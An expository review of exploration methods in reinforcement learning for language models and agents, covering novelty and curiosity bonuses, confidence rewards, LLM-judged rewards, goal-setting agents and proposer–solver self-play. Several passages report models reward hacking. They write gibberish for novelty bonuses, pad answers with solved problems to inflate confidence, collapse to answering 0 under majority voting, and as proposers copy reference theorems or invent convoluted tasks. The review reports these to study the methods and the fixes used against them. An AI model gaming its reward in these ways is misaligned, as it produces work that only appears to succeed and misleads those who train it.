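A language model has already been trained on much of the internet when reinforcement learning begins, whereas a game-playing agent starts with random moves. The model can therefore write many good answers from the start, and reinforcement learning mainly has to make them more frequent. But training stalls on problems that the model almost never solves. Researchers have tried to solve this with the same kinds of bonus rewards that helped agents explore games.

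### Where training on verifiable rewards stalls

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model writes a solution, the verifier checks the final answer, and training makes successful solutions more likely. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

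Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. If two of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92 percent, and one with a 0.1 percent chance does so about 99 percent of the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops problems on which all the attempts get the same result. This saves computation, but as *ExTra* (2026) points out, it means giving up on the hardest problems.

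Training also makes the attempts more alike. Methods that succeed early become more likely, so the model samples them more often and training reinforces them again, while other methods may vanish before they have had a chance to succeed. Researchers call this entropy collapse, because the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, falls as probability concentrates on fewer tokens. The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99 percent.

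An obvious remedy is to reward entropy. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *CDE* that this bonus depends only on the probabilities and not on the token the model picks, so a confident mistake receives the same bonus as a lucky discovery. Yang and colleagues cite strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, so it also remains unsettled in practice whether the bonuses help.

### What counts as new

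Almost every long solution is a sequence of tokens that the model has never written before, so a novelty bonus based on counting exact repeats would be nearly the same for all of them. Dai and colleagues tried to group similar solutions by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. They then sorted the embeddings into cells and counted the solutions in each cell. Most solutions fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. *ExTra* instead uses the distance between embeddings, which avoids the cells but still depends on different arguments having distinct embeddings.

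Numerical final answers are easier to count because they are short and repeat exactly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) mentions a method that gives count-style bonuses to outcomes. But two quite different proofs can end in the same number, and the method would then count them as the same outcome.

Another option is to measure how improbable the tokens were. This takes little compute, but it doesn't distinguish unusual ideas from unusual wording, such as "hence" in place of "therefore". For an agent that acts in an environment, novelty can also mean reaching a state it has not yet seen. The three methods below use improbable tokens, unfamiliar whole solutions and new observations.

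### Rewarding surprising answers

Dai and colleagues' method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, rewards solutions that the model itself finds improbable. For a solution of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | earlier tokens)

where π is the probability that the model gave to the token oₜ. (This is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity.) If every token had a probability of 0.8, B is 0.22; at 0.5 it is 0.69. The total reward is r + ω·min(|r|/κ, αB), where r is the verifier's reward, α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of r, and the weight ω falls during training. Among right answers, the surprising ones gain more probability. Among wrong answers, the confident ones lose more.

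They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four sets of competition-style problems. Average accuracy was 48.2 percent with plain GRPO and 50.6 percent with the bonus. When the bonus's weight stayed constant throughout training, the average was again 48.2 percent. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly. The gains are small in absolute terms. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 percent, which is about two more problems out of 30.

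Dai and colleagues use disagreement as the bonus for a different algorithm. This algorithm also trains a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a partial solution. They give the critic several output heads, train each on a different random part of the data, and reward the model for going where the heads' predictions differ most. Disagreement fell during training and was higher on unfamiliar problems, much as a count-based bonus would. Average accuracy was 48.6 percent with 16 heads, compared with 46.5 percent for the standard algorithm. Using two heads made almost no difference.

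The answers that surprise a model most are often nonsense. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can raise a token-based novelty score by writing incoherent text. The cap in Dai and colleagues' formula keeps a wrong answer's total reward negative, but GRPO weakens this protection by comparing answers within a group. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail and score −1. Their total rewards then differ only by the bonus, and GRPO magnifies even tiny differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Unless all eight bonuses reach the cap, the most surprising failure gets a positive advantage, whether it contains a promising idea or gibberish.

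### Bonuses for wrong answers and for right ones

In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) deliberately reward failures. Their method, first called i-MENTOR and now IMAGINE, adapts random network distillation, in which a network's prediction error shows how unfamiliar an input is. They give the network whole solutions because feeding it every partial solution would be slow and would overrepresent short ones. For example, five solutions of 253 to 701 tokens contain 2,434 partial solutions.

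Gao and colleagues give the bonus only to wrong answers. They add it after GRPO has calculated the advantages, so it never counts against an attempt. If they added it earlier, a less novel attempt could get a negative advantage merely because the others were more novel. In a group with no successes, each attempt's advantage is simply its bonus, so the model gets a signal from the 92 percent of groups that previously gave it none. This signal rewards the model for being wrong in unfamiliar ways, and they hope that some of those ways are closer to a solution.

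The main tests used a model with three billion parameters. On Countdown-4, a puzzle about reaching a target number by doing arithmetic with four given numbers, adding the novelty bonus to GRPO raised average accuracy over five runs from 38.7 to 47.4 percent. On easier school mathematics, accuracy rose from 80.8 to 82.5 percent. But DAPO, a better training algorithm, reached 46.9 percent on Countdown-4 without the bonus, which is most of the same improvement over GRPO. Adding the bonus to DAPO raised accuracy to 49.2 percent, and that 2.3-point gain is smaller than the spread between runs in the main comparison.

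In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found instead that giving a similar bonus to all answers, including wrong ones, made training unstable, because the model could earn more by producing "novel garbage". They therefore gave the bonus only to right answers, as *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also does, and measured novelty against a frozen copy of the model so that the standard stayed fixed. Gibberish then earns the bonus only if it ends in the right answer. However, the model again learns nothing from groups of answers that are all wrong, so the bonus can help with hard problems only indirectly, by preserving unusual methods on easier ones.

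Even this safer bonus, when added to DAPO, slightly lowered accuracy in mathematics and reduced scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following to below those of the model before training. The drops were modest, but Punjwani and Goldblum's explanation suggests that they could grow in longer runs. A mathematics verifier checks only a small part of what a language model knows, so no reward corrects the damage when the search for novelty disturbs the rest.

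One solution is to train one copy of the model, the explorer, with a novelty bonus and another copy, the student, without it. A filter discards the explorer's wrong, overlong and repetitive solutions and keeps the shortest correct one for each problem, up to 500 in all. The student learns to imitate these solutions and then trains on correctness alone. Several explorers can work in parallel, and the student can become the starting point for another round. Go-Explore similarly separated finding a good route from learning to follow it reliably.

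### Penalising agents that go in circles

Novelty is easier to define for an agent that acts over many turns, because the environment returns an observation after each action. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) noticed that trained agents often repeat an invalid action until they run out of steps, or walk back and forth between, for example, a fridge and a microwave. Their method records everything the agent has observed in the current episode and deducts 1/40 of the success reward each time an observation repeats. New observations don't change the reward. An agent that sees 30 repeated observations thus loses three quarters of the success reward, before discounting.

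They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through text commands, and WebShop, where it has to find and buy a product. The model succeeded in 94.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3 percent of WebShop tasks. The best comparable agent, ProxMO, succeeded in 90.6 and 67.1 percent, but those numbers come from another team's paper, and differences in training could explain part of the gap.

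A better test compared two agents that Dupty and colleagues trained for 100 steps with identical settings except for the penalty. In rooms that neither had seen in training, the agent trained without the penalty had repeated observations in 62 percent of steps, compared with 37 percent for the agent trained with it. The agent trained with the penalty found the object it was looking for in 86 percent of episodes, compared with 65 percent for the other, and succeeded considerably more often. Neither agent was penalized during these tests, so the model had learned to move on without needing the penalty, which matters for agents that will later work without any reward.

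This penalty is hard to cheat because the agent chooses its actions but doesn't write the observations. An agent in a simulated kitchen has to do something different, such as open another cupboard, to get a new observation, whereas a model that writes its own solutions can make them look novel by adding odd words.

Exact matching works in ALFWorld because the game always describes the same situation in the same words. In a research project, a log file containing the current time would look new every time the agent opened it. The penalty could also discourage useful repetition, such as rerunning a test after each change to a program or repeating an experiment to check the result. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing meanings in less regular environments, but that brings back the problem of judging which texts are really different.

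### Rewarding confidence instead

Some rewards that researchers also call intrinsic do the reverse, increasing with the model's confidence in its answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists one equal to the average log-probability of the tokens, (1/T) Σ log π. This is Dai and colleagues' curiosity bonus with the opposite sign.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether to reward a model for confidence or for surprise. Those who reward confidence argue that a trained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and makes mistakes mainly because it samples poorly. Those who reward surprise argue that greater confidence makes the model settle too early and never get beyond what it can already do. Both can be right about different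 problems, since a model can have the knowledge to solve one and lack it for another.

The best-known confidence method is Intuitor, introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the verifier in GRPO with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer. For a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0, while probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give 2.08. Zhao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems without showing it the answers. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, close to the 63.6 percent reached by a model trained using GRPO with the answers. On a coding test, its accuracy rose from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, while GRPO with the answers brought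 no improvement.

Majority voting is another way to train a model without known correct answers. The model tries a problem several times, and every attempt that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Some systems that invent their own training problems use the same reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that accuracy with this method peaked at roughly twice the starting model's.

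Voting works when the most common answer is right. If the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and its most common wrong answer 30 percent, training pushes the right answer towards 100 percent. If the percentages are reversed, training pushes the wrong answer towards 100 percent instead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves this convergence for voting. He and colleagues extend the point to all the rewards of this kind that they study, because these rewards sharpen the distribution the model started with.

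In experiments by He and colleagues, performance first rose and then fell with every such method, and the timing depended more on what the model already knew than on technical choices. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found the same pattern and attributed the decline to overconfidence, in which the model's reasoning becomes shallow as entropy falls.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that collapsed into answering 0 to science problems of every kind after 846 training steps on majority voting. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so each one earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that this kind of collapse leaves the reasoning largely intact, which may be why it does little harm to other tasks. Rewards for token-level confidence do wider damage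 because they concentrate probability on a few tokens regardless of the subject.

Zhao and colleagues saw a subtler form of reward hacking when a frozen copy of the model scored confidence. After about 100 updates, the model began adding to each answer an extra problem it had already solved, which raised average confidence while accuracy collapsed. Letting the scorer change along with the model prevented this in their runs, but results from He and colleagues cast doubt on whether it would protect longer ones. It is more reliable to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when, or to train only on a small set of problems, where He and colleagues saw no collapse.

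Confidence rewards help a model succeed at tasks it can nearly do, but they cannot replace exploration when the model's usual answer is wrong. A novelty bonus can push the model away from that answer, but it depends on a verifier to reject the many worse ones. In research or fiction without a verifier, neither reward can separate good strange ideas from bad ones, because confidence rewards favour familiar ideas and novelty bonuses favour strange ones regardless of quality.

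### A language model as the judge of progress

A language model can also supply the reward for another learner. In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, useful rewards are rare and there are too many possible situations for an agent to explore them all. But the game reports events in short messages, and a language model has been trained on enough text about such games to guess which events are good for the player.

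*Motif* (2023) used Llama 2's preferences between many pairs of game messages to create a reward for a separate agent. For example, Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase to "It's solid stone", because stairs may lead further into the game. The method needed a varied set of messages before training began, and collecting these required an agent that could already play fairly well.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) introduces ONI, which removes that requirement by having the language model judge messages while the agent learns. In the simplest version, the system looks up each message in a table. If the language model has already labelled the message helpful, the agent gets a fixed bonus. If the message has no label, the agent gets nothing for now and the message joins a queue for labelling.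 Other versions train a small network on the labels, so that similar messages get similar rewards, or ask the language model to compare pairs of messages, as *Motif* does.

The language model is far too slow to label every observation. An eight-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor labelled at most about 0.04 percent of them, or some 810,000 messages over two billion steps. The agent never waits for a label, so it still played at about 30,000 steps per second, compared with 32,000 without the language model. Zheng and colleagues report that ONI matches *Motif* on several tasks with rare rewards, using only messages that the agent came across.

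Whether this reward is intrinsic is debatable. The prompt in the paper's 2024 version states that the user prefers agents that score highly, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold. The reward depends on what happened and not on the agent's habits or learning, so it would count as extrinsic under Moreno-Bote and colleagues' test. It is better described as the designer's goal, broken into smaller steps by a language model that knows something about the game. Some models lack that knowledge. *Motif* reports that an older model, FLAN-T5, called NetHack a first-person shooter when asked about it.

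### New abilities or better sampling

A higher score after training can mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it more often finds solutions it could already write. To tell these apart, researchers let the model try each problem many times and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For example, on a test with two problems, a model might solve the first 50 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time before training, then 95 percent and 0 percent afterwards. Its average pass@1 would rise from 26 to 47.5 percent because it solves the first problem more reliably, but its average pass@64 would fall from 86 to 50 percent because it no longer solves the second.

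Researchers disagree about which of these usually happens. Punjwani and Goldblum cite one study in which base models overtook their reinforcement-trained versions when both were allowed many attempts per problem. They also cite studies in which longer training enlarged the set of problems a model could solve, or taught it to combine skills it already had. Yu and colleagues add that some models improve at mathematics even with spurious rewards, which suggests that training can bring out existing knowledge without teaching anything new.

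Gao and colleagues' results on AIME 2024 seem to reflect reliability more than variety. With one attempt per problem, GRPO solved 9 of the 30 problems and IMAGINE solved 11. With 32 attempts, each solved only one more, so the trained models seem to have had few alternatives left, with or without the bonus. Gao and colleagues show that solutions stayed more diverse during training, but they measure diversity by the same prediction error that the bonus rewards.

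Punjwani and Goldblum's separate explorers provide the strongest evidence for something new. The table shows a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average results on five sets of math problems.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 | 76.2 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| Separate explorers and student | 51.8 | 83.0 |

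The student's advantage over the starting model is about as large at 64 attempts as at one, so it can reach solutions that the starting model rarely or never found in that many tries. Novelty may not explain all of the gain, since choosing the shortest correct solutions also helped. Testing with 64 attempts also can't distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 6 percent chance of solving it in 64. If training raises its success rate to 2 percent per attempt, that chance becomes 73 percent, and an ability the model already had appears to be new.

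On this evidence, novelty bonuses mostly help small models use abilities they already have. The language models in the novelty-bonus experiments had at most seven billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks had a verifier. Yang and colleagues also note that no shared benchmark compares the methods. The clearest gains came where the environment showed whether the agent had found something new, or where a filter removed the explorer's mistakes before another model learned from them. In practice, raising a success rate from one in a thousand to one in fifty may be nearly as good as adding a new ability, as long as something can detect the successes.

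## How can an agent set its own tasks?

An autotelic agent supplies its own problems, whereas a novelty bonus only changes how a model attempts a problem that someone else has supplied. The agent has to find goals it can learn something from and work out whether it reached them when nobody is checking.

### The autotelic loop

Autotelic agents differ in their details, but most of them repeat some version of this loop:

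1. Represent goals. A goal needs a description, such as "slice the potato", and a test that recognises a sliced potato.
2. Generate a goal, for example by combining goals the agent has already reached.
3. Select one goal to work on now.
4. Attempt it.
5. Judge whether the attempt succeeded.
6. Relabel the attempt with whatever it did achieve. An agent that wanted to slice the potato but only opened the fridge still has a successful example of opening the fridge.
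7. Update the policy, the record of past attempts, or both.

Programmers used to write an agent's goals, and the tests for whether it had reached them, by hand. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for much of this work. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-based kitchen in episodes of 25 steps, and ChatGPT serves as its goal generator, relabeler and judge. The goal generator reads the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has reached, then combines two to four of them into a bigger goal, such as serving a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair. The relabeler lists up to ten things the agent achieved in an episode and when it achieved them. The judge decides whether the agent reached its goal and double-checks the relabeler's list.

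The learning method is crude. For each goal, LMA3 stores the shortest sequence of actions that has reached it, and replays that sequence to reach the goal again. This works only because the kitchen starts the same every time. The agent discovers new things by sometimes cutting a sequence short and by finishing episodes with random actions, favoring rare ones.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions, though some described the same behaviour in different words. Its stored sequences included ways to reach about 98 percent of the 69 goals that Colas and colleagues had written and never shown to the agent. ChatGPT's goal generator added only a little variety, and its complex goals were all recipes because there was little else to do in the kitchen environment. Changing the relabeler's prompt had a bigger effect. When Colas and colleagues replaced 11 simple examples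 with 11 more abstract ones, such as opening three containers, the agent's goals became more varied and stayed that way.

The judge was less reliable. Compared with human labels on 100 episodes, it rejected 9 percent of real successes and accepted 9 percent of real failures. False acceptances matter more when success is rare. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed, the judge accepts about nine of them and about eight of the 90 failures, so nearly half of the accepted attempts are wrong. LMA3 also keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, so a short failure that the judge accepts can replace a longer sequence that worked.

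Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, runs a similar loop without training a model. GPT-4, prompted to aim for as many diverse discoveries as possible, proposes the next task based on the agent's inventory, its surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task and judges the result. Voyager saves programs that work in a library for later use, so its abilities grow over time.

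### Selecting goals by learning progress

LMA3 and Voyager don't measure how fast they are improving. An agent that does can spend its time on goals where practice is helping. Suppose it has four goals and compares its recent success rate on each with its earlier rate. A fifth of the time it picks a goal at random, and otherwise it picks each goal with a probability proportional to the size of the change in its success rate.

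| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Change | Share of attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick up a cup (mastered) | 98% | 98% | 0 | 5% |
| Pick up the fridge (impossible) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| Slice a potato (improving) | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 58% |
| Fry an egg (getting worse) | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 32% |

Counting declines in performance as well as gains brings the agent back to skills it is forgetting. The agent picks some goals at random because it cannot tell a goal it could learn, but has never reached, from an impossible one.

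Measuring the success rates is harder. With 25,000 goals, testing each one once takes 25,000 episodes and reveals little about any of them. The agent could use only the results of its normal practice, but then it would miss transfer, as when learning to grow one plant makes it better at growing others. People can sort the goals into groups and have the agent track its success rate for each group, but they have to know beforehand which goals belong together.

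Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, instead train the agent to predict its own success. A language model reads a goal and the objects in the scene, and a small network turns the model's internal representation into a probability of success, C(g). Both train on the outcomes of recent episodes. The system also keeps older copies of the predictor's weights, so it can calculate learning progress as

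|C_now(g) − C_old(g)|

If the current predictor estimates a 45 percent chance of success on a goal and the older one estimates 25 percent, the estimated progress is 20 percentage points. This works even for goals the agent has never tried, because similar goals have similar representations, so an outcome on one also shifts the predictions for its neighbours. It works well only if the representations change during training. Gaven and colleagues got poor results when they kept the language model frozen. When they trained it, the representations of related goals moved closer together, while those of impossible goals moved away from them and clustered by the reason they were impossible.

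The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text world in which the agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Its goals pair an instruction with a scene, and most pairs are impossible in ways that take some thought to notice. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it must grow plants first, and plants need water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80 percent were impossible, 16 percent involved only grasping something, and 0.1 percent, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore.

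Gaven and colleagues trained a model with 248 million parameters for 500,000 episodes, using four ways of choosing goals: MAGELLAN, uniform sampling, learning progress measured from each goal's own practice record, and learning progress measured over groups of goals defined by experts. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90 percent success in every category. The agent with expert groups learned even faster. Its groups put all the impossible goals together, so a random pick selected a carnivore goal one time in five instead of one time in a thousand.

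On goals the agent had not trained on, MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 11 points on average, and by 30 points for carnivores. The practice-record method was off by 53 on average because it predicted failure on anything new. Gaven and colleagues also tested swapping in a new set of goals. When the agent was making progress on carnivores at the time of the swap, MAGELLAN carried that progress over and did as well as the expert groups. When the agent wasn't making progress on any goals, MAGELLAN had nothing to carry over, and the expert groups found new learnable goals sooner.

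### Goals that are worth learning

An agent that follows learning progress can still spend its time on pointless skills, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that hand-written formulas for interestingness always leave such loopholes, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of text about what people find interesting or boring. The method calculates learning progress as usual, then uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the weight of the boring ones by 0.001.

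They tested it in Crafter with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring variations and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If all 105 possible tasks showed equal progress, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 14 percent of the practice. Adding the language model's filter would raise that share to more than 99 percent. In the results below, a task counts as learned once the agent succeeds at least 20 percent of the time.

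| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The filtered agent also learned more tasks overall, even though it hardly practised the boring ones, probably because making a tool makes many other tasks possible. Still, the boring tasks were easy to spot. In this test they were numerical repeats, and in two other tests they were combinations of interesting tasks or the same tasks under other names. Recognising a repeat is much easier than judging which of two unfamiliar research problems will be fruitful.

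In a later experiment in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model also writes the environment. The archive of tasks soon becomes too long for the model to read at once, so it sees only a few related tasks when it invents a new one. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from the whole archive, and the model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. This relies on the model being better at judging tasks than at inventing them.

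### Inventing a task and its solution together

These systems pick a task and then find out whether they can learn it. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes searching for a new task and a change to the problem solver at the same time. The system accepts the pair only if it can show that the old solver fails the task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do every earlier task in the collection.

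Suppose a solver can reverse words of up to five letters. PowerPlay accepts reversing a six-letter word as a new task if some change to the solver makes it possible without breaking anything the solver could already do. If that change works for words of any length, reversing a seven-letter word is no longer acceptable, because the solver can already do it. PowerPlay therefore keeps looking for tasks just beyond the solver's current abilities. It takes the first pair of task and change that it finds, which favours tasks that are quick to invent, solve and check. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task.

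This process could continue forever with trivial tasks, each solved by its own new piece of code. Schmidhuber expects the solver to move beyond trivial tasks because reusing old code is often quicker to find than writing new code, and because storage eventually runs out. But none of the three conditions requires a task to be useful. He acknowledges that self-made tasks may not help with the problems people care about and may even slow the solver down. He suggests regularly adding tasks from outside to steer it.

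Guaranteeing that an agent won't forget old skills also takes a lot of computation, because the system must check that those skills still work after every change, unless it can show that the change doesn't affect them. In a language model, an update for one task can affect almost any other. Recent systems have dropped the guarantee and instead train on new tasks while measuring performance on a few benchmarks.

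### A proposer and a solver

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one language model as both a proposer, which invents programming puzzles, and a solver, which attempts them. The solver may have to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that makes a program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. In the last case, a verifier tests the program on examples that the solver hasn't seen.

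To create a puzzle of either of the first two kinds, the proposer reads a few earlier ones, is told to make something different, and writes a program and an input. Python runs the program to get the correct output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. The solver then makes several attempts. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, except that the reward is zero if they all fail. The process began with one program, which returned its input.

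This training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Training raised the average mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training puzzles were about code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion.

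The proposer's reward accounts for little of this improvement. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for puzzles, it still reached 45.4. Showing the proposer earlier puzzles mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 without them. In these experiments, a varied supply of checkable puzzles apparently helped more than training the model to propose puzzles of the right difficulty.

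### Needlessly hard and odd tasks

With eight attempts per puzzle, one success earns the proposer 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, while four successes earn only 0.5. The proposer does best with puzzles that the solver barely manages. It can't aim too high, because a puzzle that nobody solves earns nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

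where the second term removes the reward for puzzles on which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, this is highest at a success rate of about 26 percent. With 64 attempts, the best rate for the proposer is about 6 percent, so measuring difficulty more precisely pushes it towards harder puzzles.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's reward with 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the solver's success rate, and final accuracy fell by 2 percent. The new reward was highest for puzzles that the solver gets right half the time, on the theory that a mix of successes and failures gives it the most to learn from. The main weakness of both rewards is that they depend only on the success rate, not on why a puzzle is hard. One puzzle may need an algorithm that the solver hasn't learned, and another may need it to keep track of forty pointless changes to a variable.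 If the solver succeeds at each one time in eight, Absolute Zero's reward is 0.875 for both.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each unsolved theorem, a proposer wrote an easier related one for the solver to practise on. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer drifted over a long run towards long, convoluted statements. More than 80 percent of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of these statements, but training on them didn't help it prove more of the original theorems.

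Bailey and colleagues countered this by adding a third role, a guide that scores each statement for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. With the guide, statements stayed about as simple as the originals. Bailey and colleagues estimate from a curve fitted to the results that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the theorems with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. The 1.6-point gap is only a little larger than the 1.1 points by which such estimates varied. The guide is a language model, but people set its standards. They read the proposer's statements during a long trial run and adjusted the guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new flaw.

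A proposer can also make a task hard by making it defective. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that rewarding medium difficulty often leads to ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so it rewards the proposer only for tasks that pass a quality check. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of such a check by removing it from a system much like Absolute Zero. With the check, accuracy at predicting program outputs rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent, even when the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward tested. The training data had filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so a correct answer meant very little. The proposer also received the highest reward for tasks that the solver always failed, which Absolute Zero's rule forbids, and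 this may have made the collapse worse.

Better verification solves part of the problem. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes formal specifications, and a verifier accepts a program only with a proof that it meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests check just a few. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 25 percent of one set of unfamiliar problems on the first try, compared with 11 percent for a model trained only on the initial problems. But a proven program can still be wrong if the specification is incomplete. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

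### Rewarding tasks that teach the right thing

Since two equally hard tasks can teach different things, a better reward would measure how much each one improves the solver. The direct way is to train a copy of the solver on some tasks and test it, but that is slow. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the result without the extra training. Its reward compares two gradients, which describe how small changes to the solver's weights would affect its error. One gradient, g, comes from a proposed task with a verified solution, and the other, g_ref, comes from reference tasks that represent what the designer wants the solver to learn. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

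cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product and ‖g‖ is the length of g. Suppose a model had only two weights and the reference gradient were (1, 0). A task with gradient (0.8, 0.6) would earn 0.8, because training on it would also reduce the error on the reference tasks. A task with gradient (0, 1) would earn nothing, since to a first approximation it would leave that error unchanged. The success rate still decides which tasks are eligible, but no longer how much they earn.

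In the coding experiment, the reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over the last quarter of training, CompassPlay averaged 58.4 percent accuracy on coding and 50.4 percent on mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 percent for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. Each figure is an average of three runs, and CompassPlay's mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as the 2.7-point gap. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0 percent on mathematics, so the difficulty reward seems to have added nothing there.

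Calculating the gradients also takes time. With 40 GPU-hours of computing, the difficulty reward led CompassPlay by 1.8 points on coding, but with 69, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. CompassPlay also had an advantage in this comparison because its reward includes information about mathematics that the difficulty reward lacks.

In a second experiment, which used the theorems of Bailey and colleagues, the proposer found a new way to cheat. This time the reference was the solver's own proof of a theorem that the proposer could see. The proposer learned to copy that theorem, often changing only the names, because a copy points in almost the same direction as the original. By iteration 75, 96 percent of eligible statements were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed brought this below 0.5 percent. The corrected version needed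 40 percent less computing to match the difficulty reward's final total. However, the totals at iteration 150 were close, with 2,031 theorems proved using the corrected version and 2,010 using the difficulty reward, and each was run only once.

### What the designers still decide

The table shows what remains fixed in each system.

| System | Goals it can set | What judges success | What makes a goal worth choosing |
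|---|---|---|---|
| LMA3 | Anything ChatGPT can describe in a kitchen | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's opinion, given a prompt |
| Voyager | Anything GPT-4 can describe in Minecraft | GPT-4 | GPT-4's opinion, given a prompt |
| MAGELLAN | A list of instructions and scenes | The environment | Learning progress |
| OMNI | A list, or tasks GPT-4 can express in code | The environment, or GPT-4's code | Learning progress and a language model's opinion |
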